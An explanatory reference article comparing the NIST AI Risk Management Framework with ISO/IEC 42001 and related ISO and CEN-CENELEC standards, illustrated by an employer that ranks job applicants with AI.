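# Voluntary AI risk management frameworks and ISO-style management standards compared

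## What are a voluntary AI risk framework and a management standard?

Voluntary AI risk management frameworks and ISO-style management standards are two kinds of document that help organisations manage the risks of artificial intelligence. The best-known framework is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The standard usually compared with it is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. Any organisation that develops or uses AI can use either one, whatever its size or sector.

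An employer that ranks job applicants with an AI system could use either the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. With the AI RMF, its staff would ask who might lose out from a bad ranking, how to measure the problem and what to do about it, and they would use whichever parts of the document suited them. To meet ISO/IEC 42001, they would have to set up a defined set of policies, responsibilities and records, and they could then pay an outside auditor to confirm that these were in place. Both documents are voluntary unless a law or contract requires their use.

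### The publishers and their powers

NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that works on measurement and technical standards. It is not a regulator, so it does not license AI companies and cannot fine them for ignoring its advice. Congress asked for the *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF) in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST describes the mandate as a request for a voluntary resource. NIST released the framework on 26 January 2023, after several public drafts and workshops, and says more than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months. The OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental organisation's catalogue of AI policies, classes the framework as non-binding.

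ISO is a non-governmental organisation founded in 1946, with its secretariat in Geneva. Its members are national standards bodies, one per country. Some are private associations, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), and others are government offices. The members nominate experts, who draft each standard in committee and work towards consensus through rounds of comments and votes. The IEC does similar work for electrical and electronic technology, and the two bodies share a committee for information technology, which is why the AI standards carry both names. ISO earns its income mainly by selling its documents, so readers normally have to buy ISO/IEC 42001, whereas anyone can download the AI RMF for free.

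Neither ISO nor the IEC can pass laws or inspect companies, so a firm does not break any rule merely by ignoring ISO/IEC 42001. The belief that ISO standards are compulsory probably arises because large customers may refuse to buy from suppliers without a certificate, and because some laws refer to particular standards. Companies can face similar pressure to adopt a framework. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) notes that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat the AI RMF as an expected baseline.

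### "Should" and "shall"

A more useful distinction is in the verbs. ISO advises people who draft standards to reserve "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for permission, and the ISO/IEC drafting rules have a separate clause for each. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015) explain in *KANBrief 2/15*, a German newsletter on standards and safety at work, that a reader may depart from a "should" but not from a "shall".

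A voluntary standard can contain binding requirements, marked by the word "shall", because they bind only those who choose to claim that they meet the standard. ISO/TC 154's *Help & FAQ*, from the ISO committee on business documents and data, defines conformance as satisfying 100 per cent of the mandatory requirements in a standard's normative sections, which contain its binding text.

Suppose an auditor is checking an organisation against a standard that reads "The organisation shall document the likely effects of an AI system on the people it assesses." If there is no such document, the organisation has failed that requirement. Now suppose the standard instead reads "The organisation should consider the likely effects of an AI system on the people it assesses." Managers who considered the effects only briefly and wrote nothing down may have been careless, but the auditor has no firm basis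 for failing them.

A requirements standard is built from "shall" clauses, and an outside body can audit and certify an organisation against it. A guidance standard is built from "should" clauses and is not meant for certification. ISO publishes both, so not every ISO standard can lead to a certificate. ISO 9001, on quality management, and ISO/IEC 42001 are requirements standards, while ISO 31000, on risk management in general, and ISO/IEC 23894, on risk management for AI, are guidance. Training firms sell ISO 31000 certificates to individuals who have taken a course, but a company that advertises itself as "ISO 31000 certified" is claiming a status that the standard was not meant to give.

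The AI RMF is also guidance, but much of it is worded differently, as outcomes already achieved. For example, one outcome is that the organisation understands and documents the laws that apply to its AI. NIST groups these outcomes under four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) and suggests actions in a companion Playbook. An outside reviewer could assess a company against these outcomes, but NIST has set no pass mark and offers no certificate.

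The two kinds are less distinct than the verbs suggest. ISO/IEC 42001 itself contains an annex of guidance on implementing its controls. Miesner and Mattiuzzo also warn that, if a claim arises, judges and contractual partners may decide that an organisation knew of a recommendation and should have followed it.

A standard can be auditable without being strict. A "shall" clause can require an organisation to have a procedure for judging risks but let it make the judgement itself. ISO/IEC 42001 largely works this way. Dhiman points out that it governs how an organisation runs its AI, and leaves context, contract or law to determine which risks are high or unacceptable. Two certified employers could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same ranking system.

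### The vocabulary of risk

The documents share a small vocabulary, most of it older than AI, but they define risk slightly differently. ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so harm to an outsider counts insofar as avoiding it is one of the organisation's objectives. The AI RMF defines risk by combining the probability of an event with the size of its consequences, and it includes risks to individuals and society alongside risks to the organisation. For the employer, one risk is that the system marks down applicants who took a career break. Under the AI RMF's definition, the size of that risk depends on how likely this is and how much it would harm the applicants and the firm.

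Risk tolerance is the level of risk an organisation is willing to accept in pursuit of its aims. The employer's directors might accept a system that misplaces a few applicants in every hundred, but not one that misplaces women more often than men. Neither the AI RMF nor ISO/IEC 42001 prescribes a level of tolerance.

A control is any measure that reduces a risk or keeps it from growing. For example, the employer could have a recruiter read every application that the system would reject. Some risk will remain, since recruiters get tired and tend to defer to a machine's ranking. This is called the residual risk, and the directors have to compare it with their tolerance. If it is too high, they can add another control or give up the system.

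### Management systems and the people who check them

A management system is the set of policies, roles, processes and records that an organisation uses to set objectives and pursue them. The term does not refer to software. The employer's management system for AI might consist of a policy on automated ranking, a named manager responsible for it, a procedure for testing each new version, and a file of complaints and replies. Its purpose here is to make sure that the recruiter reads the rejected applications now and keeps reading them in later years.

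ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001 both build such systems around a plan-do-check-act cycle. In the planning stage, the employer decides what it wants from the ranking system, works out what could go wrong and chooses its controls. It then puts the plan into practice. In the checking stage, it measures the results, audits its own work and reports the findings to senior managers. It might find that the rejection rate for applicants over fifty has risen since the last software update. In the final stage, it corrects the fault, looks for the cause and uses what it learns in the next plan. The cycle comes from manufacturing, but it suits AI fairly well because a model that performed acceptably at launch can get worse as its input data change. ISO/IEC 42001 includes this problem, called model drift, in its annex on sources of AI risk.

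An organisation can run the whole cycle on its own. If it wants proof to show others, it can seek certification, which is an outside body's attestation that it meets a standard. The employer would hire a certification company, whose auditors would read the records, interview staff and, if satisfied, issue a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001. Dhiman reports that such certificates typically last three years, with a surveillance audit each year. ISO writes the standards but does not certify organisations.

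Accreditation is an official check on a certification company's competence, meant to keep it from certifying anyone who pays. In Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) does these checks. A company can issue certificates without accreditation, so a careful customer looks for the accreditation body's mark as well as the certifier's name.

### The documents compared

Seven documents matter most for the comparison. Two come from NIST and four from ISO, alone or with the IEC. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC, wrote the seventh, EN 18286, to support the European Union's AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements, with guidance, for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems.

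| Document | Publisher | Year | Kind | What it governs | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF 1.0 | NIST | 2023, under revision | Guidance | The management of AI risks throughout a system's life | None |
| Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) | NIST | 2024 | Guidance | Risks that generative AI creates or makes worse | None |
| ISO 31000 | ISO | 2018 edition | Guidance | Risk management of every kind, in any organisation | Not intended |
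| ISO/IEC 23894 | ISO and IEC | 2023 edition | Guidance | Risk management for AI | Not intended |
| ISO 9001 | ISO | 2026, replacing 2015 | Requirements | An organisation's quality management system | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | 2023 | Requirements | An organisation's AI management system | Yes |
| EN 18286 | CEN and CENELEC | 2026 | Requirements, with guidance | The quality management system of an AI provider | Auditable in form; CEN-CENELEC's announcement mentions no certificate |

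Several of these documents build on others in the table. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts the general method of ISO 31000 to AI. The Generative AI Profile adapts the AI RMF to systems that produce text, images, code and other content. NIST uses "profile" to mean a selection and adaptation of the framework's outcomes for a particular technology, sector or use. The table includes ISO 9001, which is not specific to AI, because it is the model for the newer management standards and by far the most widely used of them. Over one million organisations in 189 countries use it, according to ANSI's *ISO 9001:2026*.

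Much writing about ISO 9001 still refers to the outdated 2015 edition. *Training in 2027*, from the training company Behaviour, gives 16 September 2026 as the new edition's publication date. Brunato's *ISO 9001:2026 Published on September 16, 2026*, written for the certification body NSF, reports that ISO had announced that date in advance. The revision is modest. ISO describes a familiar structure with more emphasis on leadership and quality culture, clearer treatment of risks and opportunities, and a new annex that explains terms. According to *ISO 9001:2026 Transition Center for Manufacturers*, a guide from the software vendor QMS2GO, organisations certified to the old edition have until 30 September 2029 to switch, so certificates for both editions will be in use for some time.

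Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. They announced it on 30 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, instead dates its publication to October. The briefing probably confuses publication with the date EN 18286 took effect as a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard made at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Digital Policy Alert records that this happened on 14 October, after the Commission published a decision on the standard in the EU's Official Journal. That decision gave the standard its special standing under the AI Act.

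NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) is still the current edition of the framework. NIST is revising it but has not published a successor, so references to a finished "AI RMF 2.0" are premature. NIST always intended to review and update the framework regularly, but part of the present revision has a political origin. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Meanwhile, NIST has continued to supplement the framework, and in April 2026 it released a concept note for another profile, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure.

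## How does the NIST AI Risk Management Framework work?

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) has two parts. In Part 1, NIST explains how AI risks arise and what makes a system trustworthy. Part 2 contains the Core and a short account of profiles. The Core lists 72 outcomes, called subcategories, grouped into 19 categories under the four functions.

### Where AI risk comes from

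NIST calls AI systems "socio-technical", meaning that people and their surroundings influence how a system works and what effects it has. Some risks come from the software or its data. Others come from how staff use the system, who operates it, which other AI systems it interacts with, or the society around it. An engineer who examines only the model will therefore miss some risks.

When an employer uses AI to rank job applicants, a mistaken low rank may do little harm if recruiters read every application and treat the ranking as a second opinion. If they open only the top twenty, the same mistake rules the applicant out. NIST warns that people often think AI systems are more objective than humans, which may help explain why recruiters defer to a ranking.

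These influences make the risk hard to measure. The vendor's laboratory tests may not predict how the system will treat this employer's applicants, and the vendor may not disclose how it measured risk. The employer also needs a human baseline to judge whether the system is worse than its recruiters, but it may never have recorded how often they misjudge people. Finally, the applicants who bear most of the harm do not use the system, so the employer will not hear from them through ordinary user feedback.

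Developers often do not know how customers will use an AI system, and customers may not realise that their use creates risks the developer never considered. NIST therefore addresses the framework to all of them, whom it calls "AI actors", and expects each to manage the risks in its own part of the work.

### The seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

NIST names seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. The questions in the last column apply them to the employer.

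| Characteristic | Meaning | A question for the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system does what its intended use requires, and goes on doing it | Do highly ranked applicants turn out to be good at the job? |
| Safe | It does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions | Could a bad ranking put an unqualified person in a dangerous job? |
| Secure and resilient | It withstands attacks and unexpected events, or recovers from them | Can applicants raise their rank by hiding text in a CV? |
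| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system, and someone answers for its results | Do applicants know that software ranked them, and where to complain? |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system works and what its output means | Can a recruiter find out why someone came eightieth? |
| Privacy-enhanced | It protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over their information | Does the system infer an illness from a gap in a CV? |
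| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Its makers and users have dealt with harmful bias and discrimination | Do equally qualified men and women receive similar ranks? |

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. For example, a clear explanation of a system's ranking is not much use if the ranking is close to random. Accountability and transparency matter to all the other characteristics because outsiders can hardly judge whether an opaque system is fair or secure.

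NIST describes three kinds of bias, all of which can occur without prejudice. Systemic bias can arise when an industry has hired few women for decades. Statistical bias can arise when the training data include too few older applicants. Human thinking can also be biased, as when recruiters assume that whoever is at the top of a list must be best. Removing harmful bias does not guarantee fairness, because a system whose predictions are fairly balanced between groups may still be unusable for some people with disabilities.

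NIST admits that the characteristics can conflict. An organisation may have to give up some predictive accuracy to get a model that people can interpret. When data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy, which in turn affects fairness. The employer might face a conflict between privacy and fairness if only thirty of its applicants had declared a disability. It would need detailed records about them to check whether the system treats them worse, but good privacy practice is to keep as few of those records as possible.

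The framework contains no formula for settling such conflicts. NIST says that analysis can reveal a tradeoff and its size but cannot determine how to resolve it, because that depends on the values at stake. NIST asks only that organisations resolve the tradeoff openly and in a way they can justify.

### Govern, Map, Measure and Manage

The functions are groups of related outcomes. Once an organisation has some governance in place, it can carry out the functions in any order, though NIST expects most users to start with Map and then move to Measure or Manage.

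Govern has 6 categories and 19 subcategories, and applies to the whole organisation. It establishes the policies, responsibilities and habits that the other functions depend on. Under Govern 1.6, the organisation keeps an inventory of its AI systems. The *Govern* chapter of NIST's companion Playbook gives examples of questions that an organisation can answer quickly with a good inventory, such as how many models are in use and when someone last updated a particular one. Under Govern 2.3, senior executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, so the employer's directors could not leave the matter to the IT department. The third Govern category covers workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. It is an obvious target for the revision now under way, so the total of 72 subcategories may change.

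Map has 5 categories and 18 subcategories. In this function, the organisation works out what a system is for, where it will operate and whom it could affect. Map 1.1 covers the intended purpose, the expected users, the relevant laws and the assumptions behind the project. The employer would record, for instance, that it bought the system to sort applications for warehouse jobs, so that nobody later uses it to choose managers without further review. Under Map 5.1, the organisation estimates the likelihood and size of each possible effect. It can draw on past uses of similar systems, public reports of incidents and comments from outsiders.

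Measure has 22 subcategories, more than any other function, grouped into 4 categories. Thirteen of the subcategories are in one category, which covers testing systems for the trustworthy characteristics. NIST wants organisations to test before deployment and regularly afterwards, using numbers, expert judgement or both. Under Measure 1.1, organisations choose how to measure the risks they found in Map, starting with the most serious, and write down which risks they will not or cannot measure. Under Measure 2.11, which covers fairness and bias, the employer would evaluate how the system treats different groups and document the results, but it would choose the groups and the definition of fairness itself.

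The Manage function has 4 categories and 13 subcategories. It is meant to direct money, staff and attention to the risks the organisation has mapped and measured. Manage 1.3 calls for a planned response to each high-priority risk, and NIST lists four options: reducing, transferring, avoiding or accepting the risk. Manage 2.4 calls for a working method for switching off or replacing a system that behaves in unintended ways, and for specific people who know they are responsible for doing so.

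### From a mapped risk to a decision

The results of one function feed into the next. Suppose that during Map, the employer's staff notice that the vendor trained the system on the careers of past employees, few of whom took a long break from work. They record a risk that the system will give lower scores to applicants who did, many of them women who have cared for children.

They then have to judge how serious it is. A typical method, according to NIST, is to combine impact and likelihood into a score:

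risk ≈ impact × likelihood

The staff might score the career-break problem four out of five for likelihood and four out of five for impact, which multiply to 16 out of 25. The organisation can then convert the score to a rating such as red, amber or green. This method is convenient but crude, because a trivial nuisance that is almost certain to happen and a catastrophe that is very unlikely both score five. A sensible organisation will therefore also look at impact separately.

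At this point the employer can decide to stop. NIST expects users who have finished Map to know enough for an initial "go/no-go" decision on whether to design, develop or deploy the system. In *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, highlights NIST's recommendation that organisations use a solution without AI where that would be more trustworthy. For a firm with sixty applicants a year, a recruiter and a scoring sheet might well be enough.

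If the employer goes ahead, its analysts use the mapped risk to decide what to test. They could copy 200 real applications, adding an eighteen-month career break to each copy and changing nothing else. NIST's *Measure*, another Playbook chapter, suggests that organisations define acceptable limits for a system's performance and plan what to do if it exceeds them. So the managers agree before the test that an average fall of more than three places in a hundred would be too much, and the copies then fall by an average of eleven.

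That result goes to the people responsible for Manage, where the employer again decides whether to proceed. It could avoid the risk by abandoning the system, or accept it and record why. It could transfer part of the risk through a contract that makes the vendor pay for discrimination claims, though that would protect the firm's finances without helping the applicants. Or it could reduce the risk by having the vendor remove employment dates from the data. If a repeat test then shows a fall of only two places, the system is within the limit and can go into use. The employer documents the remaining two-place fall as a residual risk under Manage 1.4, for the recruiters who will use the ranking.

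NIST describes the process as iterative. If recruiters notice that the system has begun to penalise another group, for example, the staff add the new risk to the map and test for it.

NIST says that if a system presents an unacceptable level of risk, for example because severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, its development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. This is the closest the framework comes to a prohibition, but it is a recommendation, and the organisation itself decides whether its risks are unacceptable.

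### The Playbook

Many outcomes are only a sentence long, and a reader may not know how to begin. The Playbook therefore has an entry for each subcategory that explains the outcome, suggests actions, lists questions the organisation can answer in its records, and gives further reading.

The entry for Manage 1.1 in NIST's *Manage*, on whether a system achieves its purpose and should go ahead, is typical. NIST first explains that AI may not be the right solution for a given task, and recommends formally weighing a system's risks against its benefits. It then suggests five actions, including using the test results from Map and Measure, tracking risks and benefits after deployment, and examining tradeoffs in light of real uses. It also lists questions for organisations to answer in their records, such as what goals they expect to achieve with the system. The reading list includes the US Federal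 Reserve's guidance on risks from models and a research paper called *When not to design, build, or deploy*.

An employer that followed this entry would have a better-reasoned decision and a record of it, but would not learn how much bias is too much or how large a benefit would justify a given risk. NIST deliberately keeps the advice general. Its *Playbook FAQ* describes the suggestions as "specific but not too granular", so that they do not become prescriptive, and says that they are not comprehensive. NIST also says that the Playbook is not a checklist and that users can borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as they like.

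NIST repeats a good deal of material across the Playbook's entries so that someone interested in one outcome can read its entry alone, but the repetition makes the Playbook tiresome to read from end to end.

### Profiles and the gap between them

NIST describes several kinds of profile. A use-case profile applies the functions to one setting, taking account of its legal requirements, resources and tolerance for risk. NIST's examples include a hiring profile, which the employer would need. A cross-sectoral profile covers a technology or activity found in many industries, such as large language models, cloud services or procurement. The 2024 Generative AI Profile is cross-sectoral. Other bodies can also write profiles, and by January 2025 NIST was directing readers to one on AI and human rights from the US State Department, intended for governments, companies and civil society groups.

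Profiles can also describe progress over time. A current profile records how an organisation manages AI risk now, and a target profile records the outcomes it wants to reach. Comparing them reveals gaps, and the organisation then draws up a plan to close them. NIST prescribes no template. For the employer, part of the comparison might look like this:

| Outcome | Current profile | Target profile | Work to be done |
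|---|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.6: inventory | The IT department lists purchased software but does not mark which products use AI | One list of every AI system, with an owner for each | Interview all departments by March |
| Measure 2.11: fairness and bias | The employer relies on the vendor's tests | The employer tests the system on its own applicants twice a year | Hire an analyst and negotiate access to data |
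| Manage 2.4: switching off | Only the vendor can disable the ranking | A named manager can suspend it within a day | Change the contract and rehearse manual screening |

The last column is a rough work plan. Managers can add costs and dates, then decide what to do first. They would probably start with the contract, since it is cheap to change and limits the damage from every other fault. The method's weakness is that the organisation sets its own target, so a firm with low ambitions will have small gaps and a plan that looks nearly complete.

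### A profile in the making: critical infrastructure

A profile for a whole sector takes longer because its writers first have to find out what the sector needs. In April 2026, NIST began one for critical infrastructure, which includes energy, water and transport, according to ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Sheh and Stanley's two-page *Concept Note* (2026) sets out NIST's plan.

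Sheh and Stanley start from the conditions in which operators work. A water company may have pumps spread over hundreds of miles and control equipment much older than its AI software. It needs systems that behave predictably, degrade gradually when something goes wrong, and fail safely. The systems they suggest operators might adopt include AI agents that respond to cyberattacks on their own within tested limits. Others monitor a plant and watch for conditions in which engineers haven't verified that the monitoring systems work.

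NIST's next step is to consult operators, vendors, regulators and researchers, whom it has invited to join a "community of interest" with a mailing list and a planned Slack channel. It wants to learn how they use AI, which existing policies need reinterpreting, which terms confuse them and what practical guidance they lack. Sheh and Stanley expect to gather answers through seminars, working sessions and comments on drafts.

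The profile can then make general outcomes more specific. One outcome in Measure 2.6, for example, is that a system can fail safely, particularly outside the limits of its knowledge. For AI that controls chlorine dosing in drinking water, this could mean that the controller returns to a fixed dose and alerts an operator whenever sensor readings leave the tested range. One of the profile's stated aims is to help operators pass such requirements on to their suppliers.

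So far, this profile is only a plan. Sheh and Stanley do not select any subcategories or give a date for a draft. They promise steps that organisations can measure, which would make the profile more concrete than the framework.

### What the framework leaves to the user

An organisation using the framework sets its own risk tolerance, unless a law or an industry rule does so, and chooses the thresholds at which a test result counts as a failure. It also decides which risks to deal with first, which of the 72 outcomes to attempt, what evidence to collect and whom to show it to. Under Measure 1.3, the people who assess a system can be outside assessors or employees who did not build it.

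NIST leaves this open because the acceptable level of risk depends on the use and changes as technology and social norms change. The framework also has to work for every kind of organisation, under whatever laws apply. NIST considers some AI systems, such as models that improve video compression, to need no human oversight, and a rule strict enough for hiring would be unreasonable for them. NIST also warns that trying to eliminate every risk can waste scarce resources.

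Another reason is that experts do not agree on reliable ways to measure many AI risks. A threshold is unreliable if it rests on a poor measurement, and organisations can game a poor measurement. NIST is still working on measurement, and was taking comments until 6 October 2026 on TEVV-Athlon, a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems.

These are good reasons for leaving thresholds out of a document that covers all AI. They are less convincing for a profile, whose writers know the setting and the likely harms. A hiring profile could suggest a maximum difference between groups without imposing it on unrelated uses such as video compression.

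The framework's openness lets an organisation claim to be "aligned" with it after doing very little. There is no pass mark, so a company that has attempted ten of the outcomes can truthfully say that it uses the AI RMF. *Using the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide by Mulkers on a data and AI website, sets out a four-week programme that begins with a named owner and a one-page policy and ends with a "small, true RMF-aligned program" to show to a buyer, an auditor or a board member.

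Mulkers's programme has readers set thresholds for their two or three riskiest systems and test the off switch, which is more than some firms with extensive written policies have done. But a buyer who hears the word "aligned" cannot tell whether a firm has followed this programme, followed a much more thorough one, or only written the one-page policy. *Working Checklists for the NIST AI RMF*, from Airia, which sells AI software, also recognises the problem. It dismisses as "theater" a dashboard whose measurements match none of the risks found in Map, and counts a measurement as real only if it has changed a decision to go ahead.

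NIST writes that using the framework will not by itself create the accountability, culture and incentives that good risk management needs. As of 2023, NIST had not shown that the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy. It listed evaluating the framework's effectiveness among its future activities, and encouraged users to check whether their own risk management had improved.

A buyer can still learn something useful from a supplier's claim of alignment with the framework by asking for details. A supplier that has applied the framework should be able to show its current and target profiles, the limits it set before testing, and at least one case in which a test result led it to change or abandon a system.

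## How do ISO's risk, quality and AI management standards work?

ISO/IEC 42001 draws mostly on earlier standards. It takes its account of risk from ISO 31000, its routine for finding and correcting failures from ISO 9001, and the idea of a reference list of controls from ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. A company that already runs a management system for quality or information security can therefore extend it to AI. These origins also explain why ISO/IEC 42001 sets many requirements for organisations but no performance level for any AI system.

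### ISO 31000 and the risk process

ISO 31000, *Risk management — Guidelines* (2018), is sixteen pages long. It contains principles, advice on making risk management part of how an organisation is run, and a process for managing risk. Drafters of other standards have borrowed mainly from the process.

An organisation begins by defining its scope, context and criteria. The employer that ranks job applicants with AI might limit the scope to warehouse jobs. Its context would include discrimination law, a staff shortage and recruiters with too little time. Its criteria are used to judge how serious a risk is and whether the firm can accept it. If the managers agree on the criteria early, they will find it harder to change them after an unwelcome result.

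Risk assessment comes next, in three steps:

- Identification means finding out what could happen. The employer's staff might notice that the vendor's training data included few people with foreign qualifications, so the system may rank such applicants too low.
- Analysis means working out how likely this is, how bad it would be, and how well the existing controls deal with it.
- Evaluation means comparing the answer with the criteria. The staff may decide to act, to study the risk further or to leave things alone. They may also conclude that the original objective was a mistake.

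Treatment is what the organisation then does about the risk. NIST lists four responses, and ISO 31000 divides one of them, reducing the risk, into removing its source, changing its likelihood and changing its consequences. ISO 31000 also includes taking more risk to pursue an opportunity, because ISO counts any deviation from the expected, good or bad, as an effect. For example, if a ranking system finds strong candidates whom recruiters used to overlook, that is also an effect of uncertainty.

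Monitoring, consultation and record-keeping continue throughout. ISO notes that a control may not have its intended effect. For example, the employer may have told recruiters to read every application that the system would reject. If they overrule the system only once in two thousand cases, someone should check whether they are reading the applications.

A new edition is on the way: ISO's *Risk management — Guidelines*, now a committee draft, will replace the 2018 text.

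### ISO/IEC 23894: the same process for AI

ISO/IEC 23894 follows the structure of ISO 31000 and adds guidance where the general text is not detailed enough for AI. Its annexes list objectives and risk sources typical of AI, and map the risk management process to the stages of an AI system's life cycle, from early design to retirement.

ISO/IEC 23894's most useful addition to ISO 31000 is its guidance to consider consequences for individuals and for communities and societies separately from those for the business. Under ISO 31000, an employer that only wants to fill warehouse jobs quickly might hardly notice the unfair rejection of a good applicant, since another good applicant will fill the post. Under ISO/IEC 23894, the employer should consider the harm to the rejected applicant even if the firm loses nothing.

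The timing of assessments also matters more with AI. Some AI systems keep learning during use, so an assessment made at launch can become outdated.

Dhiman places ISO/IEC 23894 between ISO 31000, which supplied the general vocabulary of risk, and ISO/IEC 42001, which made risk management part of an auditable system. In its notes, ISO/IEC 42001 recommends ISO/IEC 23894 for guidance on how to carry out risk management, but an organisation can use another method.

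### What ISO 9001 means by quality

In ISO 9001, quality means meeting requirements, rather than excellence as in everyday speech. Cheap work gloves have quality in this sense if they fit, last and protect the hands as promised, while expensive gloves labeled with the wrong size do not.

The final draft of the current edition of ISO's *Quality management systems — Requirements* (2026) defines a requirement as a need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied or obligatory". For example, a glove buyer may specify a thickness and will expect each pair to have a left and a right without saying so, while the law may set a safety rule.

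ISO promotes meeting these requirements through the process approach rather than by inspecting every glove before it leaves the factory. The manufacturer looks at how it buys, cuts and stitches leather and packs the gloves, and adds checks where things tend to go wrong. It should then routinely produce good gloves.

ISO uses the term "special process" for a process whose results are difficult or expensive to validate. Welding is a standard example, because the most reliable tests destroy the weld. An AI system that ranks job applicants is similarly hard to check. The employer can see how well the people it hires perform, but it never learns how the rejected applicants would have done, so it cannot judge the system from its output alone. It has to test the system before use and control the conditions in which recruiters use it.

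ISO 9001 distinguishes between fixing a fault and removing its cause. It calls a failure to meet a requirement a nonconformity. If a batch of gloves has weak seams, the manufacturer must first deal with the batch, perhaps by restitching it. Corrective action means removing the cause so that the fault does not come back. The manufacturer might discover that a needle had worn out because nobody was responsible for replacing it, assign the job to someone, and check a month later that the seams are sound.

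The same distinction is useful for AI. Suppose an applicant complains about a low rank, and a recruiter finds that the software misread a two-column CV. Moving that applicant up the list corrects one error. Corrective action would mean finding the other two-column CVs, getting the vendor to fix the software, and testing the new version.

ISO 9001 has two limits that matter for AI. First, ISO describes the standard's requirements as "complementary" to those for products and services, so the required strength of a glove's seam, for example, has to come from the customer, the law or a product standard. Second, "product" and "service" cover only what is intended for, or required by, a customer. When a vendor sells software that ranks job applicants, its customer is the employer, not the applicants. The law may protect the applicants, and the vendor may choose to treat them as interested parties,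 but a standard built around customer satisfaction is a weak safeguard for them.

### The clauses of ISO/IEC 42001

*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (ISO/IEC, 2023) uses ISO's harmonised structure, a common set of clause numbers, headings, definitions and core text that ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001 also use. A company can therefore run one programme of internal audits for quality, information security and AI.

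National and regional bodies have adopted the text unchanged. The Bureau of Indian Standards published it as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), and CEN approved a European edition on 13 March 2026. European adoption does not by itself give the standard the legal standing of EN 18286.

Davies describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a template in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*. The word fits because the headings are fixed and each organisation supplies most of the content. Clauses 1 to 3 cover scope, references and definitions, which the Cloud Security Alliance's *What are the ISO 42001 requirements* treats as background. The requirements are in Clauses 4 to 10.

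| Clause | What the organisation must do | Main records |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Identify its roles in AI, the parties with a stake in it, and the boundaries of the management system | The scope |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | The AI policy |
| 6. Planning | Set risk criteria and objectives, design the assessments, and choose controls | Risk assessment and treatment processes, Statement of Applicability, treatment plan, impact assessment results, AI objectives |
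| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and orderly documents | Evidence of competence |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments | Results of each risk assessment, treatment and impact assessment |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, audit the system internally and review it at senior level | Monitoring results, audit programme and findings, results of the management review |
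| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and remove their causes | An account of each nonconformity, the action taken and its result |

Clause 4 requires an organisation to decide which roles it plays, since the same company can develop one system and be a customer for another. In the job-ranking case, the vendor produces the system, the employer uses it, and the applicants are "AI subjects". The organisation also decides what its management system covers. The employer could include recruitment and leave out the software that schedules warehouse shifts, in which case even flawless recruitment records would contain no information about shift scheduling.

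Clause 5 requires the policy to suit the organisation's purpose, provide a basis for setting objectives, and commit the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and to improving the management system continually. CEN's *Information technology*, a draft of the European edition, reproduces these conditions. Fairness is not one of them, but an employer would be well advised to include it in the policy, because later decisions about objectives and risks have to be consistent with that policy.

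Risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment appear in both Clause 6 and Clause 8. The organisation designs its methods and makes its plans under Clause 6, then carries them out under Clause 8. It repeats the assessments at planned intervals and when something significant changes. If the vendor replaces the model behind the ranking, the employer cannot rely on last year's assessment, even if the product's name is the same.

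Clause 7 requires whoever checks the ranking for bias to be competent, and the employer must keep evidence of this, such as records of training or relevant experience. Under Clause 9, an internal auditor checks whether practice matches the plans and the standard. The auditor can be an employee or an outsider, but should not audit their own work. Senior managers review the findings, and Clause 10 deals with whatever has gone wrong in the same way as ISO 9001.

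### Assessing and treating AI risk

Clause 6.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 first requires the organisation to set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. The standard defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", without ISO 31000's reference to objectives. A note allows the organisation to adopt a definition that suits its field, so a medical device maker could keep the harm-based definition that its safety engineers already use.

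The risk assessment process must then produce "consistent, valid and comparable results" when people repeat it. If the recruitment department calls a risk trivial and the legal department calls the same risk severe, the method probably needs clearer scales. The assessors identify risks that could help or hinder the organisation's AI objectives. They consider the consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies, estimate a realistic likelihood where they can, and compare the level of risk with the criteria.

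For treatment, the organisation:

1. selects options for dealing with the risks
2. works out which controls it needs to carry them out
3. compares those controls with the list in Annex A, to make sure that it has not overlooked a necessary one
4. adds controls of its own where Annex A is not enough
5. writes the Statement of Applicability and a treatment plan
6. gets approval from designated managers for the plan and for the residual risks.

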